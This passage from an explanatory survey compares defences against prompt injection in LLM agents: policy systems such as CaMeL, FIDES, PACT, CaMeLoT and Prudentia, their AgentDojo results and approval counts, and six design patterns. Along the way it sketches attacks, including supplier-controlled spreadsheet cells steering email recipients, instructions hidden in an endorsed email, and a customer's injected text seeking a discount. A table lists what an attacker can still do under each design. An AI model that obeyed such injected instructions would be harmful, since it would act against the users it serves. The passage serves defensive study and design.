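*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) treats systems of this kind as a family. All of them, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, leave decisions about actions to fixed rules outside the model. Somebody has to write those rules, and in CaMeL each tool's policy is a Python function. Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. Willison wrote that he had trouble thinking through such policies himself, despite two decades' experience in application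 security.

PACT, by Fan and colleagues, tries to produce the rules automatically. It gives each argument of a tool a role, such as "target" for a recipient or file path, "command" for something a program will run, and "content" for the body of a message. Each role requires a minimum level of trust. A value that combines others has the lowest trust of any of them:

trust(*z*) = min(trust(*x*), trust(*y*)).

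For `send_email`, the recipient must come from a source trusted at least as much as the user's own words, while the body may come from anywhere. The harness checks every argument and blocks the whole call if any of them fails. It therefore blocks the call if the address comes from a supplier's cell, but allows it if the cell affects only the total in the body.

CaMeL and FIDES also seem able to make this distinction, although Fan and colleagues argue that both systems judge a tool call only as a whole and so can't. Costa and colleagues describe a FIDES policy that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message, and the CaMeL policy in Willison's example also applies only to the recipient. PACT adds a way to assign the roles from the tools' descriptions, so nobody has to write a separate policy for each tool.

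In the full AgentDojo test, PACT completed between 38.1% and 46.4% of tasks on the three strongest models, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. No attack succeeded against either system. But the test used only 27 attacks and, judging by the reported percentages, only one to three of them succeeded against the same models with no defence, so the result is weak evidence of PACT's security. The automatic labelling is a more serious concern. On 20 real tools, PACT assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right provenance to 77.4% of values. A mistake can block a harmless action, but it can also give a supplier's text the trust due to the clerk.

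Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, makes CaMeL's rules easier to work with by checking a program against them before any of it runs. CaMeL detects that the clerk's program breaks the policy only when it reaches the last line, after the quarantined model has done its work. CaMeLoT maps the steps the program could take, marks where each variable comes from, and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends the planning model a description of the path, and the model can then write a better program. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the whole task, such as requiring a program that opens an incident ticket to eventually close it. It assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it rejects some safe programs. CaMeL still has to check actual addresses at run time.

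When a policy blocks something the user wants, most of these systems ask for approval. In the expenses example, the system asks for approval for every address in the sheet. As with Claude Code, approval is a weak safeguard when there are too many requests.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) counted the approvals needed by FIDES and by an ordinary agent that, like many products, asks before every important action. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals for the AgentDojo tasks it completed, and FIDES needed 18.8. By this measure, labels save the user work because the harness has to ask only about actions it can't show to be safe.

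The team then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model takes the policies into account to avoid breaking them. With o4-mini, it cut approvals from 36.8 to 19.2, while task completion fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.2%. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without asking anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

Prudentia saves some approvals by asking the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten actions. This can make one mistake more harmful, because any instruction hidden in the email also becomes trusted. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would recognise and refuse every harmful request, so they measured the number of interruptions but not how well people deal with them.

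### Designs for narrower agents

A developer who doesn't need a general-purpose assistant can often avoid tracking labels. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) collected six designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six follow one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The table applies each design to the expenses assistant.

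| Design | How the assistant would work | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a few fixed actions and never sees their results | Falsify the data those actions use |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading the sheet | Change the contents of an email already in the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each invoice and returns only a number or a yes or no | Give a false answer about one invoice |
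| Two models | The planning model handles the sheet's contents only by name | Change a value that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Change a value, unless a policy on labels forbids its use |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its answer | Put instructions in the data that the model reads for the answer |

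Unlike the others, context minimisation protects against the person making the request. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to win a large discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the harness then deletes the request, so the customer's text is no longer in the context when the model writes the quote.

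Map-reduce probably suits the expenses assistant best if the amounts are in separate invoices rather than a single column. One model call per invoice extracts an amount, and ordinary code checks that each answer is a number and adds them up. A supplier can get a false amount recorded for his own invoice, which he could do anyway by sending a false one, but he can't affect how the assistant reads anyone else's.

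Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language models. They apply only the two-model design, out of the six, to a software engineering agent. Such an agent often has to read third-party documentation to find out what to do next, and the planning model can't learn that from a variable's name.
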